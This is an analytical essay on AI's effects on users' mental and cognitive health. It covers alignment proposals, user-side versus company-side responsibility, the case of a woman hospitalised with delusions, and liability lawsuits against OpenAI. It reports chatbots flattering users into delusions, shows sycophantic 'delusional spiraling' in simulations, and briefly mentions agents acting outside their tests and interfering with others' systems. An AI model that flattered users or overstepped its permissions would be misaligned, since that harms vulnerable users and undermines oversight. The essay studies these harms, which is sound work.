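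Kirk and colleagues don't offer a rule for resolving these dilemmas. Their most useful point is that "do what the user wants" may have no single meaning even with one user. They call for studies of real use instead of simulations, for mathematical accounts of when a system influences a person, and for tools that warn users about patterns they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose "positive alignment", which means building AI systems that remain safe and also actively support human flourishing in ways that users and communities choose for themselves. They call most existing work "negative alignment" and describe safety work as a "floor without ceiling", because it rules out bad behaviour without describing good behaviour. They compare this to twentieth-century psychology, in which psychologists learned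 much more about diagnosing and treating illness than about what makes a life go well.

Positive alignment would affect every stage of AI development. Developers would write tests that measure flourishing, select good conversations for training as well as filtering out bad ones, and give systems long-term memory that could support users' growth.

The proposal's boldest claim is that a positive aim could prevent harms that prohibitions miss. Developers now tend to deal with harms one by one, sometimes after people have suffered them. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a model that aims to help people flourish might avoid sycophancy without a separate rule against it. They support this mainly by analogy with psychology, where some research has found that cultivating well-being also reduces psychiatric symptoms. The analogy makes the idea worth testing but is weak evidence about language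 models. They concede that it is easier to agree on what counts as preventing harm than on what counts as flourishing, and that a model that can't reliably follow people's intentions is unlikely to serve anything as complicated as their flourishing.

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers at the main machine learning and language technology conferences. Of about 18,000 papers published in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, and 10 concerned threats to users' cognitive or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of skills through relying on AI. Seven leading AI developers also gave these threats little attention in the technical documents they published between 2022 and 2025.

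A keyword search could easily miss a paper on sycophancy that never mentions mental health, and psychologists mostly publish elsewhere. But even if the search missed nine relevant papers out of ten, the true number would be about 100, or roughly 5% of the papers on safety.

Chalkidis and Søgaard give several reasons for the neglect, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. The law already makes companies deal with discrimination and illegal content. Encouraging people to use a product less is bad for business. The gradual loss of a skill is harder to identify than a toxic sentence, and academics have an incentive to work on problems that yield quick publications. Universities also tend to follow the industry's agenda. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no clear incentive for companies to fix the problem voluntarily, so they call for public information campaigns and regulation as well as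 technical changes.

| Proposal | What it would add | What it might mean for a student who has a model write her essays |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | A new aim for alignment | Developers study how months of use have changed what she asks for, and the system points the change out to her |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | A research programme within alignment, alongside safety work | She can choose a model that tries to make her a better writer by the end of term |
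| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Regulation and public information, along with technical changes | The assistant asks what she wants to argue before it drafts anything, and regulators make sure that companies take the risk to her skills seriously |

Kirk and colleagues want alignment researchers to draw on psychology and the study of how people use machines, and Chalkidis and Søgaard want experts in those subjects to work with AI researchers. Neither group asks for a wholly separate field.

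### Whether broad alignment makes this redundant

The broad definition of alignment already requires a system to serve its user's good, so one can fairly ask what a separate concern for users would add.

Widening AI ethics to users would add nothing to the broad definition, but it could change what researchers test. According to *Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems*, a 2025 essay, most tests of "aligned" models measure honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness by checking whether an answer avoids falsehoods, does no detectable harm and helps complete a task. The model that writes the student's essays could pass all three, because each essay may be accurate, harmless and exactly what she asked for. A test of the model alone can't detect what happens to her over a term. The UN panel says in its *Preliminary Report* that evaluators must assess the whole system in use, including the people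 who use it.

The objection would be right about a company that adopted the broad definition and then followed its users for a year, because that company wouldn't need a separate heading for their health. OpenAI has moved a little in this direction with its tests for emotional reliance, but the conference papers Chalkidis and Søgaard counted suggest most of the field hasn't.

### The risk of dilution

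Christiano and Cotra defend narrow definitions of alignment, and people who worry about an AI takeover have particular reason to agree. If "alignment" also covers flattery, essay-writing and loneliness, a company could announce great progress on alignment while still being unable to control its most capable systems. AI agents already acted outside their tests and interfered with other people's systems in 2026, and the *Preliminary Report* describes keeping such agents controllable as an unsolved problem.

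The aims can also conflict in practice, as Jha and colleagues show with efforts to make models more reliable. Protecting users' health could create a similar conflict. To notice that someone is becoming dependent, a system needs a detailed understanding of that person's psychology, which would also make it better at manipulating them. A researcher who fears an AI takeover might prefer that no system had that understanding.

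Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a very broad definition of AI safety, a field related to AI ethics, that includes any research project that aims to reduce harm from AI. They argue that a field's boundaries affect how researchers set priorities, who works together and which experts politicians listen to. They would judge each project on its merits rather than by whether the harm it addresses is catastrophic or in the future.

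This is a good reason to include work on users' health, but it doesn't settle how much to do. Someone who believes that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone will rank control far above deskilling, however broad the field is. So far, though, users' health has received so little effort that ten times as many papers would still be few compared with the rest of safety research.

Bengio and colleagues faced a similar choice about scope in their 2026 report. They narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They kept human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk along with effects on jobs, while they list loss of control under malfunctions. They mention socioaffective alignment only as a topic that some researchers want studied further.

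Their arrangement avoids most of the dilution problem, because one report can cover both users' autonomy and loss of control without calling both alignment. Jha and colleagues recommend a similar separation in research, with more precise names for different harms and different groups of reviewers for different ideals. Cotra's complaint is about what "aligned" should mean, so it gives no reason to stop studying users. The dilution objection is therefore much stronger against putting users' health under alignment, as Kirk and Laukkonen and their colleagues do, than against including it in AI ethics.

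### Earlier alarms and weak evidence

People have long worried about what machines do to the mind. Chalkidis and Søgaard trace the subject back to the American doctor George Miller Beard, who published a book on nervousness and its causes in 1881. More recently, some researchers have argued that heavy use of digital devices causes a decline in adolescents that resembles early dementia, a claim other researchers dispute. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers took a far more favourable view of technology in 1998, arguing that a reliable tool can become part of a person's mind. A sceptic might say that chatbots are just the latest cause for alarm, and that earlier worries about calculators passed.

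The calculator example is less reassuring than it seems. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that calculators do little or no harm to the abilities of adults who already know arithmetic. We can infer little from this about a child who hasn't learned arithmetic yet, or a student who has never written an essay unaided. Unlike a calculator, which gives everyone the same answer, a chatbot can also respond to what a user seems to want to hear, and its developer can retrain it on that user's approval.

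These differences show why chatbots might do more harm than earlier tools, but not how much. The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is mixed, especially on AI companions. Bengio and colleagues define autonomy as a capacity for self-rule. It involves having values that are one's own and being able to act on them, and both depend on the ability to understand, plan and regulate oneself. Researchers haven't agreed on how to define or measure autonomy in this setting, and they have few long studies to draw on. (Because Bengio and colleagues treat emotional dependence and mental illness mainly as threats to self-rule, their framework is a better fit for epistemic health than for emotional health.)

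Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge similar weaknesses in the studies they rely on. Most of these studies are one-time surveys that ask people about themselves, often in narrow groups such as Replika users or members of Chinese online communities.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm. For users' health, how much evidence an action needs depends on how much harm it would do if the worry turned out to be wrong. An unnecessary study wastes some money, and a company can reverse an unhelpful change to its chatbot, so the present evidence is enough to justify studies and changes of this kind. It is a much weaker basis for the enforced time limits that Chalkidis and Søgaard think are probably necessary, because a limit could cut off the housebound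 woman when she most needed someone to talk to.

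## The objection that this shifts responsibility onto users

Once a company or a regulator sets out to protect users' health, it has two kinds of remedy to choose from. A product-side measure is one that the company carries out, such as changing a model's training, defaults, safeguards or marketing. A user-side measure asks the user to act, for example by taking breaks, checking answers or improving their AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being able to judge what they produce. User-side measures usually cost the company much less. Critics fear that concern for users' health will therefore end up as a burden on users. Their objection has four steps:

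1. Attention to users' health leads companies and experts to recommend user-side measures.
2. Those measures do little against a product designed to be persuasive.
3. Users who come to harm anyway look careless, because somebody had warned them.
4. The company escapes blame and has less reason to change the product.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, cite a line that OpenAI shows users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They think it subtly shifts the work of checking onto the user. Suppose the man who quarrelled with his brother saw a line like this every evening. If he loses in court, his relatives may say he should have checked, and perhaps nobody will ask why the chatbot agreed with him for six months.

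None of this follows logically from caring about users' health. Someone could study the man's decline and conclude that the company should retrain its chatbot. The objection is a prediction about what institutions tend to do, so its strength depends partly on what they have done before.

### Gambling and climate change

Responsibilisation means making individuals answerable for a harm that institutions are better placed to prevent. It can happen even when the advice given to individuals is sound. For example, it is good advice for casino visitors to decide beforehand how much they can afford to lose, but the advice becomes a problem when it replaces scrutiny of the casino.

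Gambling is the usual example. Critics of the industry, including a 2024 *Lancet Public Health* commission, argue that it steered policy and research towards people who gambled too much and away from its own practices, which encouraged them to do so. This can happen without anyone falsifying a result. A researcher who asks what is different about people who lose their savings will study their impulsiveness and debts. She is less likely to study how quickly gambling machines take their money, and a government that reads her work will probably pay for counselling before it regulates the machines.

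Climate change is a second case. Maitra and colleagues describe how the idea of responsible consumption turned a political problem into one of personal virtue, so that critics attacked the campaigner Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles. They see the same habit in discussions of AI's energy use. News reports give the energy used by a single query, and some people have urged users to stop thanking chatbots, while the chatbots suggest follow-up questions that encourage people to keep typing.

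One might reply that individuals and institutions can both be responsible. Maitra and colleagues agree in principle and say they don't want to excuse individual misuse, but they worry that discussing one will draw attention away from the other. They cite research on climate debates in which talk of individual responsibility and talk of systemic causes often crowded each other out.

But crowding out isn't inevitable. In many countries, the law requires drivers to wear seat belts and manufacturers to fit them. The drivers' duty would be useless without the manufacturers' duty, which may be why one didn't displace the other. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes isn't tied to a duty on the company in this way, because the company can add the warning and leave the chatbot unchanged.

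### A patient who understood the technology

An exchange in the journal *Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience* shows how the objection arises between people who mostly agree. It began with a case report, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), which describes a 26-year-old woman, Ms. A, who worked in medicine and had no history of psychosis or mania. She had never worked with chatbots, but she had extensive experience with the language models behind them and firmly understood how they work.

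Ms. A began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness wasn't possible. But it also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

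Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Antipsychotic medication cleared the delusions, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant she took for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first stay, after she had slept little while travelling, the delusions returned and she spent another three days in hospital.

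Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped form her delusions before her first admission. They caution that the stimulant, lack of sleep, an existing mood disorder and what she called a predisposition to "magical thinking" may all have contributed, and that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

They suggest two warning signs in how people use chatbots. One is immersion, when a person spends time with a chatbot to the exclusion of other people. The other is "deification", or treating the chatbot as a superhuman or god-like intelligence. For prevention, they propose studying whether it helps users to restore their sleep, take "digital detoxes" and improve their AI literacy. In their last sentence, they call for government regulation and safer products.

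In a 2026 letter to the journal, a psychiatrist at Columbia University objected to this emphasis, pointing out that Ms. A already had the literacy the report recommended and that it hadn't protected her. Researchers have known since ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, that people readily sense a mind behind typed conversation, even when they know better. Companies chose that format anyway. They call their products "AI", which recalls characters in science fiction films, and give them faintly mystical logos, and their chief executives compare them to experts with doctorates and Nobel Prize winners. A user who trusts a chatbot as an oracle will keep paying for it. On this view, deification is the predictable result of design and marketing, and recommending literacy without saying so shifts responsibility from developers to users, as happened with gambling.

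(His argument doesn't depend on the executives being wrong. A model could be better than any professor at mathematics and still be a poor guide to whether a dead brother has left a message.)

The letter-writer concedes that the report documents the case carefully, identifies features of chatbots that could encourage delusions, and makes a reasonable call for regulation and safer products. He says education alone can't overcome deliberate persuasiveness, but he doesn't reject it, and he would like AI literacy to teach that "AI" is itself a constructed category.

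In reply, the case report's lead author agreed that prevention needs measures aimed at users and at products. For products, he listed less sycophantic chatbots, better detection of mental health problems, stronger warnings and more therapeutic responses. He compared AI with tobacco and guns, where he thinks consumers and manufacturers should ideally share responsibility. But he said those industries have tended to resist safety improvements that reduce profits, often acting only after regulation or lawsuits. Users had also complained when OpenAI released a less flattering model, which suggested to him that flattery, which endangers some people, is what makes chatbots popular. He wasn't optimistic that companies would choose safer but less profitable products.

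That pessimism strengthens the letter-writer's case. If companies won't change their products unless they are forced to, then recommending both kinds of measure will in practice lead only to the user-side ones.

But it matters who gives the advice. Ms. A's doctors could tell her to sleep and to stay away from ChatGPT at night, but they couldn't retrain the model. She decided to use it only for professional purposes in future. Such advice is ordinary care when it comes from a doctor, but it would be much easier to criticise if it came from the company that built the chatbot, because the company had other options. A single case also can't show that AI literacy is useless. Pierre and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it and to see it as magical, and knowledge may protect people who are less sleep-deprived than Ms. A was.

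### Whose health and whose duty

The most direct answer is that the person whose health is at stake need not be the person with the duty to protect it. If a toymaker uses lead paint, doctors test the children's blood, but the toymaker has to change the paint. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that this division is normal. The public is the group most vulnerable to plane crashes and the side effects of medicines, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have the main responsibility for preventing them.

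This answer works best when a design choice causes the harm and the company can reverse it. With flattery, for example, researchers measured the effects on people, but the obvious remedy is to train chatbots differently. Without evidence about users, a company could truthfully say that nobody had shown its product to be harmful. Ignoring users' health would therefore protect companies too, probably more effectively than a warning label.

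The answer works less well when the outcome depends on how people choose to use an accurate tool. In the fraction experiments, people who had asked for hints did better on their own than people who had asked for answers. A developer could make hints the default, but a student in a hurry would turn them off, so some of the responsibility for learning fractions belongs to the student or her teacher.

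Even where the answer is right in principle, companies have reasons to act as if it weren't. A disclaimer costs almost nothing, while a less agreeable chatbot may lose customers to a competitor. Maitra and colleagues note that the companion app Character.AI reminds users that its characters aren't real people, and that Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". They ask why products that need such warnings are freely accessible to teenagers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". That sounds respectful, but it also says in advance who will be at fault. (A company can use a warning again in court, if it argues that the user misused the product.)

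Saeri and colleagues describe a related danger, the "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many parties ends up belonging to none of them. A developer can say that users should be careful, a school that parents should supervise, and a parent that the government should have regulated the app.

One way to avoid shifting responsibility onto users is to judge a product by what happens to people who ignore its warnings. Companies know that many users won't read them, just as carmakers know that some drivers will be tired. If a chatbot is acceptably safe only for people who follow the warnings, the company hasn't done its part, however good the warnings are.

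### Who is in a position to act

Four considerations help decide who should have a duty: whether a party knows about the danger, whether it can prevent the harm, how much of a burden prevention would be, and how much it gains from the activity. For harm from a chatbot used for personal advice or companionship, they apply roughly as follows.

| | Knowledge | Control | Cost of acting | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
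| Developer | Sees patterns across millions of conversations, but little of any one life | Can change the model for everyone | Engineering work and perhaps lost customers | Revenue and data |
| Adult user | Knows their own life, but not how the model was trained or changed | Can check, stop or ask someone else, though less easily once dependent | Small for checking one claim, large for giving up an only companion | Help and comfort |
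| Child | Little understanding of the product or the danger | Little, and less against a product that encourages attachment | Possibly high, if friends use it too | Help and entertainment |
| Parent | Knows the child, but may never see the conversations | Can set rules at home | Time, arguments and some of the child's privacy | Little, directly |

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, use the first two considerations to make the case against developers. They start from the modest principle that people have a duty to avoid contributing to harm that they can prevent and that a reasonably prudent person could foresee. They then compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of young men killing themselves as its hero does. Goethe couldn't know how each reader would take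 the book, and he couldn't change it without publishing a revised edition.

A game developer has more control, because it can release updates after seeing how people play. An AI company has less control than either over the exact words its users read, because they help create them. Voinea and colleagues argue that the company nonetheless has more responsibility, because it can monitor conversations, detect recurring kinds of harm and change the product at any time. When users complained of sexual harassment by Replika's chatbots, the company updated the chatbots to reduce erotic role-play.

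Voinea and colleagues accept that some risks are unforeseeable and that monitoring software misreads sarcasm and context. But they think companies make certain risks predictable by blurring the line between fiction and reality. For example, a companion may tell a user that it missed them yesterday, in an app that looks just like the one they use to text their friends. They say that withdrawing the product may be the responsible choice if serious harm recurs despite real efforts to prevent it.

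The table also shows why the developer can't have all the duties. The man with the brother knows that he has stopped ringing his two friends, but the company doesn't know unless he mentions it. The company knows, or could find out, that an update made its chatbot more agreeable, which he has no way to discover. So it is reasonable to ask him to notice changes in his own life and the company to notice changes in its model. Swapping these duties would mean giving him access to the company's test results and having the company monitor his friendships.

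Benefit is the weakest of the four considerations, because almost everyone involved gains something. It is mainly useful for deciding who should pay. A company that earns money from lonely users has less reason to complain about the cost of protecting them than a parent who earns nothing from the app.

When the user is a child, nearly every consideration places responsibility on someone else. Parents have duties, but what they can do depends on what the company provides. If an app has no reliable age check and gives parents no sign of how long a child has been talking to it, a parent who has never heard of the app can do very little. The same reasoning applies to an adult in crisis, whose control may fall to something like a child's for a week. Ms. A had plenty of knowledge the night before she went into hospital, but much less control.

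### What can fairly be asked of users

On these criteria, it is fair to ask adults to do things that demand little of them, are within their power and depend only on what they can know. A lawyer who cites cases that a chatbot invented has failed in an ordinary professional duty, and even Maitra and colleagues think courts have rightly penalised such lawyers. It is fair to expect the man to have a solicitor read the will before he sues, but not to expect him to work out from within the conversation that a chatbot has been flattering him.

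A more ambitious proposal would make helping people adapt to AI part of alignment itself. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) call this bidirectional human-AI alignment. One direction is the familiar aim of aligning AI with people's goals and values. The other is "aligning humans with AI", which means supporting people and societies as they adjust to AI in how they think and behave.

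The content is broader than the name, which sounds like what the objectors fear. An earlier and longer version, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), sorted more than 400 papers under the two directions. The human side includes learning how AI systems work, thinking critically about their output and adjusting one's trust to their record. It also includes auditing deployed systems, studying their effects on society and regulating them, none of which an ordinary user could do alone. The review found that work on people's understanding mostly explained particular AI decisions and paid too little attention to teaching general AI literacy.

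The proposal is a useful reminder that even a good model needs users who understand it. Its weakness, for the objectors, is that it pairs the two directions without establishing which should come first when either would work. If a chatbot flatters people, a company could train the flattery out or teach people to discount it. By the criteria above, training it out is better, because one company can do that once, while a billion users would each have to learn to discount the flattery.

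How much we can rely on user-side measures also depends on whether they work, and the evidence is better than the objection's second step implies. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested an interactive lesson in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose between responses to earn a reward, and they see how a model can learn to use emotional appeals. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this lesson or to a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated purpose, or promoted certain hotels.

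The lesson reduced the odds that a chatbot would persuade someone by 42%. If the chatbot had persuaded half the people who watched the video, it would have persuaded about 37% of those who took the lesson. That 37% is very uncertain, as the results are compatible with anything from 26% to 49%. The persuasion task came soon after the lesson, so the effect may fade over time.

It is less clear that the lesson made people more discerning. Those who took it were less likely to give in to each of the three chatbots, including the one raising money for Save the Children. Among the people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the scam, which Fan and colleagues see as a sign of discernment. But that compares only the people each chatbot persuaded, and they may have differed in other ways.

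Two studies in education suggest that teaching changes how people use AI more than whether they use it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils worked with a language model on science problems, at least in the short term. Pupils who hadn't attended struggled to choose good prompts and to challenge poor answers. The paper recommends teaching practical habits as well as facts about AI, and testing what pupils do instead of relying on what they say. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) reports that students' AI literacy predicted whether they relied on AI critically or uncritically, but not how much they relied on it, which their motivation predicted better. A literacy course might therefore help a student spot a chatbot's mistakes but still leave her unable to write an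 essay without it.

Simple warnings have done worse, making no difference in the writing-assistant experiments. Fan and colleagues cite other research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't reliably make it less persuasive, and they think such measures treat people as passive recipients. Their lesson may have worked better because it gave people practice instead of only informing them.

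There may also be a limit to what any warning can do. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly from what she hears. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she says which way she leans, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true fact at random, while a flattering one picks or invents whatever best supports what she just said.

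Each piece of evidence is weak, only one and a half times as likely to appear if the claim it supports is true as if it is false, but the effects multiply. If a user thinks the chatbot is impartial and sees twelve more pieces of evidence for a false claim than against it, her odds for the claim reach 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of something untrue. This happened in about half of the simulated conversations with a chatbot that always flattered.

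The researchers then warned her that the chatbot might be flattering her, but didn't tell her how often, and she adjusted for it as well as anyone could. Her risk fell a great deal, but it stayed higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were flattering. Above that level, the flattery became so obvious that she stopped trusting the chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements didn't solve the problem either. One that flattered her only with carefully chosen facts was harder to detect than one that made things up.

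Chandra and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns would help but wouldn't eliminate the problem, and that people who spiral into delusion aren't necessarily lazy or irrational. They regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That isn't quite right, because the simulated user hears from nobody but the chatbot, and a real one can ring a friend. (If she has stopped ringing her friends, the simulation becomes more realistic.)

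Some measures divide the work between the company and the user. In cognitive forcing, for example, the company builds a program that prompts users to think about a problem before it shows them the AI's answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of ways to help people rely on language models appropriately, cites earlier research reporting that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

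Reminders to take a break are similar, but the case for them rests more on argument than on trials. Voinea and colleagues suggest that chatbots should show people how often and how long they have been talking, as phones do with screen time, but they don't test the idea. A proper trial would have to look separately at the heaviest users, because a reminder that helped most people stop ten minutes earlier might do nothing for someone who talks to a chatbot all night.

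### What experts and the public think

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to survey 272 AI experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The survey had three rounds, and after each one the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable, with typical ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. For responsibility, they gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for almost every risk and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. Affected members of the public mostly received 2 or 3. One expert wrote that giving them responsibility "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

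The report's results section describes the responsibility that experts assigned to users as moderate at most, but its discussion section describes it as moderate to high for many risks, along with that of some kinds of company. Either way, the experts wanted users to add a layer of protection, not replace the work of developers and governments.

Most of the 24 risks have little to do with users' health. The closest match, "overreliance and unsafe use", came eighth among the experts' main concerns but only twentieth for severity. The survey also used a single rating of responsibility to cover who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. A high score for developers could therefore mainly reflect their skills. Still, the different senses of responsibility apply to developers here, since they build the systems and can change them.

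Members of the public gave similar answers in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 960 American adults. Respondents said in their own words who should address potential harms: 48.9% mentioned governments and regulators, 46.7% AI companies and 11.6% users. They could name more than one, and 29.5% said the work should be shared. Some who mentioned users wanted them to check answers and think for themselves, and others said users would first need to be told about the dangers.

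The respondents were unusually experienced with generative AI (93% used it), so the percentages may not hold for the whole country. The wording of the question probably matters too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier American survey in which people assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations. People answering an open question name whoever comes to mind first, and someone who doesn't mention users may still think users have duties.

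Survey participants also readily described mistakes they could see, such as invented facts, but seldom mentioned decisions that companies make earlier, such as how they collect data or what they disclose about a model's limits. An AI literacy course that taught people only to spot errors would not teach them about those decisions, but one that also explained how companies train and sell chatbots might make people more likely to hold those companies to account, which is close to what the psychiatrist who wrote to the journal wanted.

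### The danger of treating users as helpless

Taking the objection very seriously may lead to the opposite mistake of describing users as passive. Many users understand their situation well. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who had made ChatGPT into a boyfriend and said she didn't believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were. Another person, who used a chatbot to imitate someone who had died, said they "just wanted to pretend it was really him". Voinea and colleagues compare this to being moved by a novel, a comparison they think is fairer to such people than assuming they are deluded.

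People also don't always follow a chatbot's advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. In 46 of them, the student ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong. In only 13 did the student follow incorrect advice. The researchers took this as evidence that the students weren't relying on the AI too much. However, in another 46 conversations, students followed advice that was correct but irrelevant, and also got the answer wrong. Counting those, misplaced trust was slightly more common than misplaced distrust. Because students made both kinds of mistake, telling all of them to be more sceptical would have helped some and hurt others.

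We can respect people's agency without blaming them when things go wrong. We can offer someone a lesson in how chatbots work because she is capable of using it, and still hold the company responsible for what its chatbot told her. User education and company responsibility can even support each other. The user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation knew that the chatbot might flatter her, but she had to guess how often from its replies. A real company could measure how often its model agrees with people who are wrong and publish the figure, so that users would have less to guess.

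## How courts and laws divide responsibility

The moral criteria for assigning duties have rough counterparts in the law. When someone sues over harm from a product, American courts mainly use three ideas to decide who should pay: defective design, failure to warn and misuse.

### Defects, warnings and misuse

Suppose an electric heater tips over whenever a cat brushes against it, and a wider base would have cost a dollar. The heater's design is defective even if the factory built every one exactly to plan, and the manufacturer is responsible. Courts ask whether the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The injured person can often rely on strict liability, which means they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

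Failure to warn covers dangers that remain in a well-designed product. An allergy tablet may make people drowsy, and there may be no better formula, but the manufacturer has to tell people not to drive after taking it. If it gives that warning, someone who takes a tablet, drives anyway and crashes bears much of the responsibility. The manufacturer bears much more of it if it knew about the drowsiness and didn't warn people.

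Misuse of a product moves responsibility to the user. A man who lifts a running lawnmower to trim his hedge can't expect the manufacturer to pay for his injuries. Misuse is a much weaker defence when the manufacturer could have foreseen it. People stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under them may still be defective.

Courts can also split responsibility. If a jury puts the damage at $1 million and the user's share of the fault at 30%, the company would typically pay $700,000.

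The man who quarrelled with his brother didn't misuse his chatbot, since he only talked to it about his troubles. He could argue that its easy agreement was a design defect. The company would probably point to its warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known test of the misuse defence concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide. In August 2025 his family sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family argues that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

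OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the full chat history shows ChatGPT didn't cause the death. Carrier Management reports that, according to the company, ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times. The company also said Adam had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by breaking the terms of use and deliberately disguising his intentions to get around the safeguards.

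The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. OpenAI says the family quoted the chats selectively, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

Neither side's account has yet won in court, and OpenAI's points differ in strength. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT changed the outcome, but safeguards are supposed to protect people who have such thoughts. The referrals could help either side, since they may show that the safeguards worked as intended or that the software repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued.

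The breach of terms seems weaker to me than the other points — no company can make a foreseeable use unforeseeable by forbidding it.

If OpenAI could expect some distressed teenagers to disguise what they were asking for, Adam's conduct was closer to a foreseeable misuse of a product, such as standing on a kitchen chair, than to an unforeseeable one, such as trimming a hedge with a lawnmower.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

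Raine is now one of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought twelve lawsuits together under that name in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal questions that the cases share. Murphy found the cases complex enough to justify coordination, but he didn't consider whether any of the allegations were true.

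The original request covered eight of the lawsuits. Five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI fostered psychological dependency through ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability, which could replace human relationships. They present emotional reliance as the result of a design defect.

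Swift (2026) counted about two dozen lawsuits in the group in July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The group had grown to 33 by 1 December and is now before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

Courts have not yet settled whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Product liability law traditionally covers only products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that a ruling in OpenAI's favour on this question would decide the litigation. That probably overstates the ruling's importance, because the families also claim negligence, which can apply to services. But they would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

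OpenAI takes the same position in Florida, where victims of a 2025 university shooting have sued. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in one of those cases, OpenAI also says it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

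The families' best precedent is an early ruling from 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product, but only for harm arising from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). She also said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the free-speech defence undecided.

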